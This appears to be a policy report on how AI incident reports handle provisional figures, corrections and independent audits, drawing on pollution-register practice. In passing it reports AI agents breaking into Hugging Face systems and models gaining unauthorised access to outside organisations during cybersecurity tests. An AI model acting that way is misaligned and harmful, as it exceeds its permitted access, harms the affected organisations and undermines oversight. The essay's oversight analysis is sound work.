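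All these periods start when the company learns of something, and outsiders can rarely tell when that was. In the Medicare case, Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, while Tom's Hardware reports that it took 84 days to notify the Australian agency. The two figures can both be right if the 84 days are counted from the breach itself, which would mean that OpenAI took nearly two months to notice it. An incident report should therefore list the dates of the event, its discovery and the report separately.

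### What may still be provisional

The Code expects a first report by the deadline, an interim report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The first report should contain:

- the start and end dates, or the best approximation
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's part in the incident
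- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can wait to report an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns in its monitoring data, such as earlier near misses. It answers to the best of its knowledge and notes what it doesn't yet know.

The end date, the number of people affected, the size of the harm and much of the chain of events will be provisional in the first report. The name of the model, the date of discovery and the unit of counting usually shouldn't be, since the company can choose the unit on the first day. Interim reports should narrow the numbers and suggest a cause. By the final report, the company should have settled everything in its own records. Some figures for harm outside the company may still be estimates, and the report should label them as such.

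Article 73 is less detailed. It allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but sets no deadline for the second. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of these has to include a count of people or systems. A developer that learns more "may" send an amended report but doesn't have to, so a wrong first figure could stay on file indefinitely. If California shortens its deadline to 48 hours, more first figures will be wrong, and the lack of a duty to correct them will matter more.

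The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how long it takes to produce good figures. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. If the Code's five days had started then, a first report would have been due on 26 July, three days before METR's investigators arrived, and an interim report by 23 August. The investigators received a nearly complete set of transcripts during their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, so the figure of 700 agents could have gone into the interim report but probably not the first one.

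OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point about the wider review of its agents in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was trying to balance transparency with "gaining a clear understanding from petabytes of agent activity logs". That is a fair reason for a first report to contain rough figures but a weak reason to delay it, since a company can disclose that its agents have entered somebody's systems without yet knowing how many were involved.

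### First figures that changed

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on state-sponsored hackers who had used its coding tool. The first version said that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". A note dated the next day corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The first version gave a total as a rate. If "multiple" means about five and "thousands" means at least 2,000, the original rate was at least 400 times too high. The note includes the date and both wordings, so readers can see what went wrong.

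Anthropic also records changes to its system cards, though not always as fully. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to describe the risk from the models' alignment as "very low" instead of "low", to match a later section of the card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a score from 70.7% to 70.6% and dated the change but gave no reason. A tenth of a point hardly matters by itself, but without a reason, readers can't tell whether someone mistyped one number or found a fault in the scoring that could affect other scores.

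A change in the number of incidents is harder to interpret. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic promised to update the post if any details changed. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

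If the July review should have caught the fourth incident, its count of three was wrong and needs a correction. If the incident happened later, or in tests the review didn't cover, three was the right count in July and the total has since grown to four. The difference affects how far readers should trust the review.

A chart of incidents over time also depends on which date it uses. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, places the first three incidents between April and July. A chart based on the date of disclosure would put all three at the end of July, making it look as if the models had suddenly become more dangerous. A chart that counts entries would show only one incident, because the monitor covers all three in a single entry.

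Some apparent corrections only change the unit being counted. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that 700 agents had carried out the attack "instead of one or two agents", making the incident much larger than people had believed. The earlier number may have come from counting models, of which there were two. The attack began on 11 July and was fading by the 12th, but the newspaper spread it over six days, which is about how long the message board was active in METR's data.

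METR also had to revise its view of how complete its evidence was. During its first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that had written those 15. They found only 3 of the 15, or 20%. With so few messages, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and put the share at roughly 30%.

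OpenAI then supplied the larger set of transcripts. This time METR could trace 99 out of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, and 93 of them to the exact action that wrote the message. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If METR had published after its second visit and counted only the attackers in its transcripts, it could have reported at most 285 attackers. The completeness check showed that this count would have been far too low.

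OpenAI handled its updates sensibly by adding notes dated 29 July and 26 August to the top of its original announcement. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes aren't evidence of a failure in public reporting, but that changing the claims silently would be a failure. He is right, though a dated note is most useful when it also repeats the old claim, so that a reader who remembers a different number doesn't have to search for an archived copy.

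### Revision codes

Corrections are routine in the American pollution register. A facility that finds a mistake in an earlier report submits a revised form with a code for the reason. These codes would need little change to work for AI incidents.

| TRI code | Reason for the revision | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| RR1 | New monitoring data | The developer recovers more logs or transcripts |
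| RR2 | New emission factors | A new test gives a better estimate of the failure rate |
| RR3 | New data on a chemical's concentration | A customer reports how many of its users had the faulty feature |
| RR4 | Recalculation | The developer removes duplicates or corrects its arithmetic |
| RR5 | Other | Anything else, with an explanation |

A facility uses separate codes to withdraw a form, for example because it never reached the reporting threshold. An AI developer would need the same option if its model turned out to have played no part in an incident.

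The register's form has no field for the old figure. Someone who downloads the data for 2019 twice, several years apart, may get two different totals and will need both copies to see which plants changed their reports. An AI report should keep the old figure beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change.

For the medical assistant, the record might look like this:

| Date | Old value | New value | Reason |
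|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | None | 7,311 people, estimated | First report |
| 20 March | 7,311 people | 5,960 people | New data: backup logs cover the two missing months |
| 14 April | 5,960 people | 5,120 people | Recalculation: 840 people had two accounts each |

Suppose the developer adds a fourth line in May, changing 5,120 people to 310 because only 310 of them acted on the advice. The figure would fall by 94%, but nothing about the incident would have changed. The 310 belong in a separate entry for people who took a wrong dose, and the 5,120 should stay as it is. The pollution register has a fixed unit, but an AI register would need a rule against changing the unit in a correction. Otherwise, companies could improve their record by changing what they count.

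Such records depend on companies tracking incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. If each logged case had a permanent number, a revised report could cite that number, and readers would not mistake the revision for a second incident.

### Will corrections look like admissions?

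Companies have some reason to fear corrections. If a developer first reports 300 victims and later 3,000, a plaintiff's lawyer can argue that the company was careless or tried to hide the truth, and newspapers will probably write that the incident was ten times worse than the company first admitted. American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof that a company was negligent, but many have allowed reports written after an accident as evidence.

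METR, an outside investigator, writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting independent researchers in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers have to take its word for them.

Several existing rules make candid reporting less risky. Under US rules for medical devices, a manufacturer's report that a device may have contributed to a death is not necessarily an admission that it did, and the manufacturer may still deny it. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. *Incentives for Self-Policing*, an EPA policy from 2000, goes further by reducing fines. A company can avoid the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was if it finds the violation through regular checks,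 discloses it within 21 days, normally corrects it within 60 days, and meets some other conditions.

An AI law could combine these ideas by providing that a correction is not by itself evidence of fault, and that a company won't face a penalty for a wrong first figure if it labelled the figure provisional and corrected it promptly. The protection should cover only the act of correcting, so injured people could still sue over the incident and use the company's logs as evidence.

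Companies could then report low figures first, while the public is paying attention, and raise them quietly later, but the revision record makes this easier to detect. If first figures were honest guesses, about as many should go down as up, and the chance that 18 or more of a developer's 20 revisions would go up is only about 1 in 5,000. Such a pattern could still be innocent, since victims often come forward slowly and early counts of harm tend to be low everywhere. The authority could allow for that by comparing the developer with others that report the same kind of incident.

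Punishing corrections would be worse, because a developer that found its first figure was too low would then have a reason not to correct it.

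## Auditing the reported numbers

Developers can correct a figure only after someone finds the mistake, and they have little reason to look for mistakes in figures they like. Outsiders can check a figure by looking for contradictions within the reports, comparing it with outside measurements, redoing the calculation from the original records, or repeating the measurement.

A factory in Portland, Oregon, that makes parts for Boeing aircraft shows how much the choice of check matters. It reported to the TRI that it released 164 pounds of chromium compounds to the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017, and the figure stayed near that level for two more years. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, came across these numbers while mapping cancer risks from industrial air pollution. EPA had already asked the plant about its data, but apparently did not pursue the matter further after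 the plant answered that the data were accurate.

Boeing's reported chromium figure was far too high because the company had started to count all the chromium in the materials it bought, without subtracting what ended up on aircraft or in its pollution filters. EPA had found the factory by looking for odd numbers, but identifying the error required the calculations behind them, which Oregon's environment department makes facilities hand over. Those calculations supported a release of 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium, the form that causes cancer, in 2016. EPA's method assumed that about a fifth of the reported total was hexavalent, which would have been roughly 400 pounds.

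### Contradictions within the reports

EPA's computers compare each new report with the plant's earlier ones and with the rest of the form. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes searches for plants whose releases changed sharply, that reported the same quantities for more than two years, or that kept large amounts of a volatile chemical on site but reported that little of it escaped into the air. Other searches find plants that gave different figures to another EPA programme. EPA staff then call the plants where an error would matter most, such as those with the largest releases of persistent chemicals.

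Many of these oddities have innocent explanations. A plant's releases can jump because it doubled its output, or stay about the same because it runs the same process every year. So it makes sense to ask the plant before assuming an error, but asking works only if somebody there rechecks the calculation.

ProPublica's reporters tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to create the highest cancer risks. Of the 109 that responded, 71% confirmed their figures and 29%, or about 32 facilities, found errors. Some had put a number in the wrong place or confused the amount they bought with the amount they released. The 29% can't be applied to the whole register, because a search for the highest apparent risks also picks out plants that overstated their releases. The confirmed figures aren't necessarily right, since Boeing had confirmed its figures too.

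ProPublica reports that when the EPA penalises a company over the Toxics Release Inventory, the reason is almost always a missing report rather than an inaccurate number. Companies may report reasonable estimates, and without a measurement it is hard to prove that an estimate was unreasonable.

Some checkers can't fix the errors they find. The European register listed 693,000 kilograms of chromium in the water discharged by one power station in 2017. The true figure was probably 693 kilograms, so somebody may have mixed up the units. According to *Environmental ranking of European industrial facilities by toxicity and global warming potentials*, the European Environment Agency identified the mistake but generally can't change the data itself. It has to ask the country concerned to correct the data, and countries don't always do so.

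An AI authority could run similar searches with almost no effort. A success rate of 37% from 20 attempts must be wrong, because 7 successes make 35% and 8 make 40%. A developer whose users doubled while its yearly count of harmful answers stayed at exactly 412 should have to explain why. But a figure can be consistent with everything else on the form and still be false. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone*, warn that desk checks before publication cannot replace verifying and enforcing compliance.

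### Comparing reports with outside measurements

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air releases that plants reported to the TRI with the concentrations that EPA's pollution monitors measured. Plants reported large drops in their releases, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

That doesn't prove that the plants lied. A monitor picks up everything that reaches it, including traffic fumes and releases from workshops too small to report. If the reporting plants cause 40% of the lead at a monitor and cut their releases in half, the concentration falls by only 20%. When a plant slips just below a reporting threshold, the reported total also drops, but the air changes little. A plant that adopts a new emission factor may report a drop that never happened, without meaning to mislead anyone.

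Outside measurements can also expose figures that are too high. NACWA, an association of American sewage agencies, compared TRI data with sewage works' own monitoring of industrial waste. Some factories had reported releasing sulphuric and other acids that they had actually used to neutralise alkaline wastewater. Neutralising uses up the acid, so a factory that does it properly should report zero releases.

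When nobody has measured a plant's pollution, a checker can compare the reported figure with another record of the plant's activity. Peng and colleagues matched coal-fired power stations in the TRI with a federal database of the heat each station got from its fuel. Stations with advanced mercury controls release roughly 0.03 to 0.28 pounds of mercury per trillion Btu, a unit of heat. A station with these controls that used 50 trillion Btu in a year should release between 1.5 and 14 pounds. A report of half a pound would imply a release rate one-third of the lowest in that range.

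After 2009, some stations' figures did imply releases below the range. The researchers call the method preliminary. They matched reports to fuel figures by location, within 5 kilometres, so the two may not cover exactly the same equipment. A low ratio is a good reason to ask for a station's calculations, but it doesn't prove that the station misreported.

*Who's Counting?*, by the Houston clean-air advocacy group GHASP, applied the Texas regulator's findings of under-reported petrochemical emissions to the whole country. The result suggests how large the problem might be, but only if plants elsewhere make the same errors as those in Texas.

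### First digits and Benford's law

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large sets of data, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. A quantity that grows by 10% a year takes just over seven years to get from 100 to 200, but only about one year to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much more time with 1 as its first digit. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with each digit d:

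P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law works best for data that span several powers of ten, as chemical releases do. When people invent or guess numbers, they tend to spread the first digits too evenly or to favour certain ones.

In the monitored concentrations, the frequency of digits declined from 1 to 9 much as the law predicts, so De Marchi and Hamilton expected the reported releases to follow the same pattern. The reported releases of lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

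Inaccurate doesn't have to mean dishonest, and the register's own rules can distort the digits. If 100 out of 1,000 plants enter range code B, and a data tool displays each as 250 pounds, all 100 figures begin with 2:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law, 1,000 reports | 301 | 176 | 125 | 97 | 79 | 67 | 58 | 51 | 46 |
| 900 such reports and 100 in code B | 271 | 258 | 112 | 87 | 71 | 60 | 52 | 46 | 41 |

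An analyst who forgot about the codes might take the extra 2s for fraud.

A good fit with Benford's law proves even less. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested the total releases of 7,684 facilities in areas with past flood disasters. On average, the share of totals beginning with each digit was within about 0.35 percentage points of the share the law predicts. The paper took this as a sign that the data had no widespread errors or manipulation.

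That conclusion is too strong, because the test can't detect an error that affects every figure equally. Suppose every plant reported half of what it released. The figures that now begin with 1 would be those that should have begun with 2 or 3. Under Benford's law, 17.6% of figures begin with 2 and 12.5% begin with 3, which adds up to 30.1%, the same share that should begin with 1. The reported figures would fit the law perfectly even though all of them were wrong. Adding up all of a plant's chemicals could also hide a problem with one of them, such as lead.

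Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to compare lead reports before and after EPA tightened its rules on lead in 2001. The later reports seemed more accurate, although the chance of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. The researchers suggest that plants had invested in better procedures to comply with the new rules, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. The new rules also ended range codes for lead, which could have brought the reported digits closer to Benford's law even if plants measured no better.

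Benford's law will be of little use for AI reports, at least for now. Success rates run only from 0 to 100%, and there are too few reports of other quantities. Among 100 honest figures, about 21 to 39 might begin with 1 by chance.

### Verification in emissions trading

European Commission guidance requires each operator in the EU's emissions trading system to submit a verified report by 31 March every year, even if nobody suspects an error. The verifier is normally a firm that a national body has accredited.

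The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the operator to give the verifier its permit, its approved monitoring plan, a description of how data get from the meters to the report, and evidence that its measurements meet the required uncertainty tier. The verifier looks for outliers, gaps and unlikely trends. If it finds any, the operator has to support its explanation with evidence, so an assurance without evidence, like Boeing's, would not be enough. The verifier then traces figures back to the original records, compares them with outside data and repeats calculations.

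Even original measurements may need scrutiny. Peng and colleagues cite a survey of Japanese factories in which about half of the data from direct monitoring seemed unreliable because the factories had measured too rarely. Between 30% and 40% of all the data were questionable because the emission factors were outdated or unsuitable. Repeating the arithmetic would not reveal either problem.

The verifier's opinion must give "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the report contains no material misstatement. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error beyond the uncertainty the rules allow. It is material if, alone or together with others, it exceeds a set share of the total, or if it could change how the authority treats the report.

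The European Commission sets that share at 5% for small and medium installations and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A power station that emits 600,000 tonnes may therefore have errors of up to 12,000 tonnes, worth €840,000 at €70 a tonne. Three errors of 5,000 tonnes in the same direction would together exceed the limit, although each alone would not.

When data are missing, the operator must fill the gap with a conservative estimate. The monitoring regulation, as Eurlexa reproduces it, defines "conservative" as using assumptions that prevent an underestimate of the year's emissions. For a gap in a continuous measurement of concentration, the operator uses the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the average is 200 grams per cubic metre and the standard deviation is 10, the missing hours count as 220, so a broken meter costs the operator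 money.

An AI authority could apply this method to missing logs. The medical assistant's thirty days of logs recorded about 81 affected people a day. If the daily count had a standard deviation of 15, the developer would have to assume 111 people for each of the sixty missing days. The total would be about 9,100 instead of 7,311, which would give the developer a reason to keep its logs longer.

But the figure later obtained from backup logs was 5,960, so the conservative estimate would have been more than 50% too high. It would be a poor number to add to a national total. The authority could use the conservative figure to decide which rules apply and publish the central estimate beside it.

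### A reported zero

All of these checks start with a filed figure, but a report that lists nothing can be misleading, as California found. A 2023 law requires its state agencies to disclose each year which "high-risk automated decision systems" they use, meaning systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions on matters such as jobs, credit or criminal justice. The agencies reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*.

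The main change was that the state's technology department had met with agencies and questioned them about their answers. The state had not suddenly bought six systems. Its prisons department had used one of them, which predicts whether inmates will reoffend, for at least ten years. The technology department also found that six other systems that had looked high-risk at first were not.

The agencies may have answered honestly the first time. A prison official who makes the final decision might not think that a computer's score "assists" with it. But readers of the first inventory couldn't tell whether the reported zero was correct or came from that misunderstanding.

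To test a reported zero, an auditor needs a list from another source, such as contracts or software budgets. The news site CalMatters doubted the 2025 inventory because it knew of counterexamples, including a fraud-detection system that had paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

A developer that reports no incidents will still have security alerts, user complaints and messages from companies whose systems its models reached. An auditor could pick 200 of the year's alerts at random and investigate each one. If none of them should have led to a report, the 95% upper bound on the share of all alerts that should have is about 1.5%. If the developer had 10,000 alerts, as many as 150 could still be unreported incidents. The auditor would do better to read all the most serious alerts and sample the rest.

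### What the AI rules allow

AI developers do not yet have an equivalent of the emissions verifier's yearly visit. Some existing and planned measures check the reported figures, while others check only the procedures used to produce them.

| Measure | Status | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, annual independent audits | Required from 2028 | Procedures; figures only if the audit's scope includes them |
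| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Who may verify or audit AI, and on what terms |
| California, SB 53's rule against false statements | In force | Figures about catastrophic risk, once somebody shows they are false |
| EU AI Office's powers | In force | Figures, records and the model itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Whatever the developer lets them see |

An audit's scope affects which errors it can catch. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework can confirm that staff ran the required test and that a manager signed the result, but the success rate could still be wrong. If Illinois wants its audits to catch such errors, auditors will have to recompute at least some of the numbers.

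According to Random Length News, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Both bills seem mainly to cover who does the checking. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's office recommended going further by requiring independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

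SB 53's rule against false statements applies to numbers, but a mistake like Boeing's would probably qualify for the rule's good-faith exemption. The rule may discourage lying, but it doesn't assign anyone to look for errors.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents and information from a provider and fine the provider if they are incorrect or misleading. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to source code. These powers would support all four kinds of check, but the Office must decide each time whether to use them.

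Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An evaluator who watches a test can see which runs the staff discard, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. But because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can narrow it when the results become embarrassing.

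The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found most relatively weak in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Recomputing a success rate

To recompute the result of a capability test, an auditor needs more than the final spreadsheet:

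- a list of every run the developer started, including those it stopped or left out, with the reason for each exclusion
- the full transcripts of what the model did
- the exact version of the model, with its prompts, tools and time limits
- the scoring code and the rule for counting cheating, with the date of every change

The excluded runs are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer reports 2 successes in 40 attempts, with an upper bound of 17%, and clears its model because the threshold is 20%. The auditor's list shows 46 runs. Three of the six missing runs crashed before the model did anything, so the developer was right to leave them out. In the other three, the model completed the attack but the scoring program crashed before saving the result. The correct result is 5 successes in 43 attempts, with an upper bound of about 25%, so the developer can no longer rule the capability out.

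In this example, an auditor could not have found an error by rerunning the scoring code on the 40 saved results. The auditor needed the list of launches, preferably from the computing system that started the runs rather than from the team that wrote the report. METR's check for missing transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation served the same purpose.

A developer could also edit its records before the auditor arrives. This is harder if the developer deposits a digital fingerprint of the log with the authority on the day of the test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters a single character. It can't show whether the original log was complete.

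Repeating the test is the most independent check, but also the hardest to interpret. If the developer reports 30 successes in 100 attempts and the auditor gets 22, somebody may have made a mistake, but a gap of at least that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The auditor also has to use the same version of the model, so the developer needs to keep old versions available. An incident can't be repeated, although an auditor can put the same questions to the faulty model and see how often it gives the same wrong answers.

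### Recounting the people harmed

The medical assistant's developer reported in its April correction that 5,120 people received a wrong dose. To check this figure, an auditor would need the conversation logs, the search that found the wrong answers, the method for spotting people with two accounts, and the dates the logs cover.

The search could have flagged people who got the right dose or missed people who got a wrong one, so the auditor draws a random sample to check for each mistake. The first sample contains 200 of the 5,120 people the search flagged, and 190 of them did get a wrong dose. That is 95%, or about 4,860 of the 5,120. The second sample contains 2,000 of the 400,000 users the search didn't flag. Four of them also got a wrong dose, perhaps because the assistant had written the number out in words. That is 0.2%, or about 800 of the 400,000. The corrected total is about 5,660,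 which is 11% more than the developer reported.

The auditor shouldn't accuse the developer of an error yet, because the reported figure may be almost exactly right. With only four cases, the number of missed people could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,000, and the total from about 5,100 to 6,900. If only 20,000 of the unflagged users had ever asked about the drug, the auditor could draw a second sample from those users alone and get a much narrower range with the same amount of work.

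### How large an error matters

A 5% limit would work reasonably well for a large count, allowing an error of 256 people in 5,120. It works badly for small counts, since 5% of three deaths is less than one and any mistake would be material. That is probably the right result for deaths, but it would be excessive for three scraped cars.

Under the other half of the EU's definition, which is more useful for AI, an error of any size is material if it could change how the authority treats the report. If a developer reports 49 deaths and serious injuries when the right number is 51, the error is only about 4%, but the correct count puts the incident over California's threshold for catastrophic harm. Reporting 7,311 people as 7,500 would have no such effect.

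A percentage limit is even less suitable for a success rate from a small test. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the smallest possible error, one misjudged run, changes the rate by 10 points. The 95% interval of 7% to 65% reflects the size of the test and is not a misstatement. The auditor should get exactly 3 of 10 when recounting the same runs, and should treat a difference as material if it changes the conclusion about the capability threshold.

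The Commission's 30% margin for compute allows for uncertainty in the estimate, but it shouldn't excuse a provider that forgot to include 10% of its chips. The emissions rules make the same distinction by excluding permitted uncertainty from the definition of a misstatement.

### Who audits, who pays and who sees the records

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In emissions trading, the operator contracts and pays the verifier, but the verifier must be independent of both the operator and the authority and must work in the public interest. The contract must also allow for extra paid time if the verifier finds problems, so that the verifier doesn't have to end the investigation early because of a low fee.

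These rules may not be enough. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In the experiment, other auditors worked under different terms, which included random assignment to factories, pay from a central pool and repeat measurements of some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. An AI authority could copy most of this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

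Finding enough auditors may be harder. People who understand these models well often work for the developers or soon will. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi and others published in November has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, but an authority that barred everyone with a recent connection to a developer might have few candidates left. It could instead require auditors to disclose such connections and to wait a few years before auditing a former employer or joining a developer they have audited.

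Cost is a stronger objection to auditing the pollution register than to auditing AI reports. More than 21,000 facilities report to the TRI, and EPA staff contact only hundreds of them a year. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, so an authority could audit all of them. Recounting the medical assistant's victims would mean reading the conversations of 2,200 users. At three minutes per user, that would take 110 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person. Repeating a long capability test costs far more, so it makes sense to do so only when the result is near a threshold.

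Random selection could reduce the cost further. If the authority checked one report in ten, a developer that filed twelve reports a year would have a 72% chance of at least one audit and wouldn't know in advance which reports would be audited.

Confidentiality is the hardest problem, because the transcripts an auditor needs may contain patients' medical questions, unpatched software flaws or instructions for a weapon. EPA has dealt with a milder version of this problem in the voluntary surveys described in its *TRI Data Quality Reports*, where it promised plants secrecy and checked their threshold decisions and release calculations. Such surveys can reveal common mistakes, but careless plants may decline to take part, and the public doesn't learn which figures were wrong.

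An AI auditor could read sensitive records on the developer's premises and take away only the results. For the test with the missing runs, the auditor could publish "reported 2 of 40, recomputed 5 of 43, three successful runs omitted" without giving an attacker anything useful. Before the auditor read medical conversations, the developer could replace each user's name with the same code number throughout, so that the auditor could still spot duplicates. If a developer refused to show some of the records, the auditor should say which figures nobody could check.
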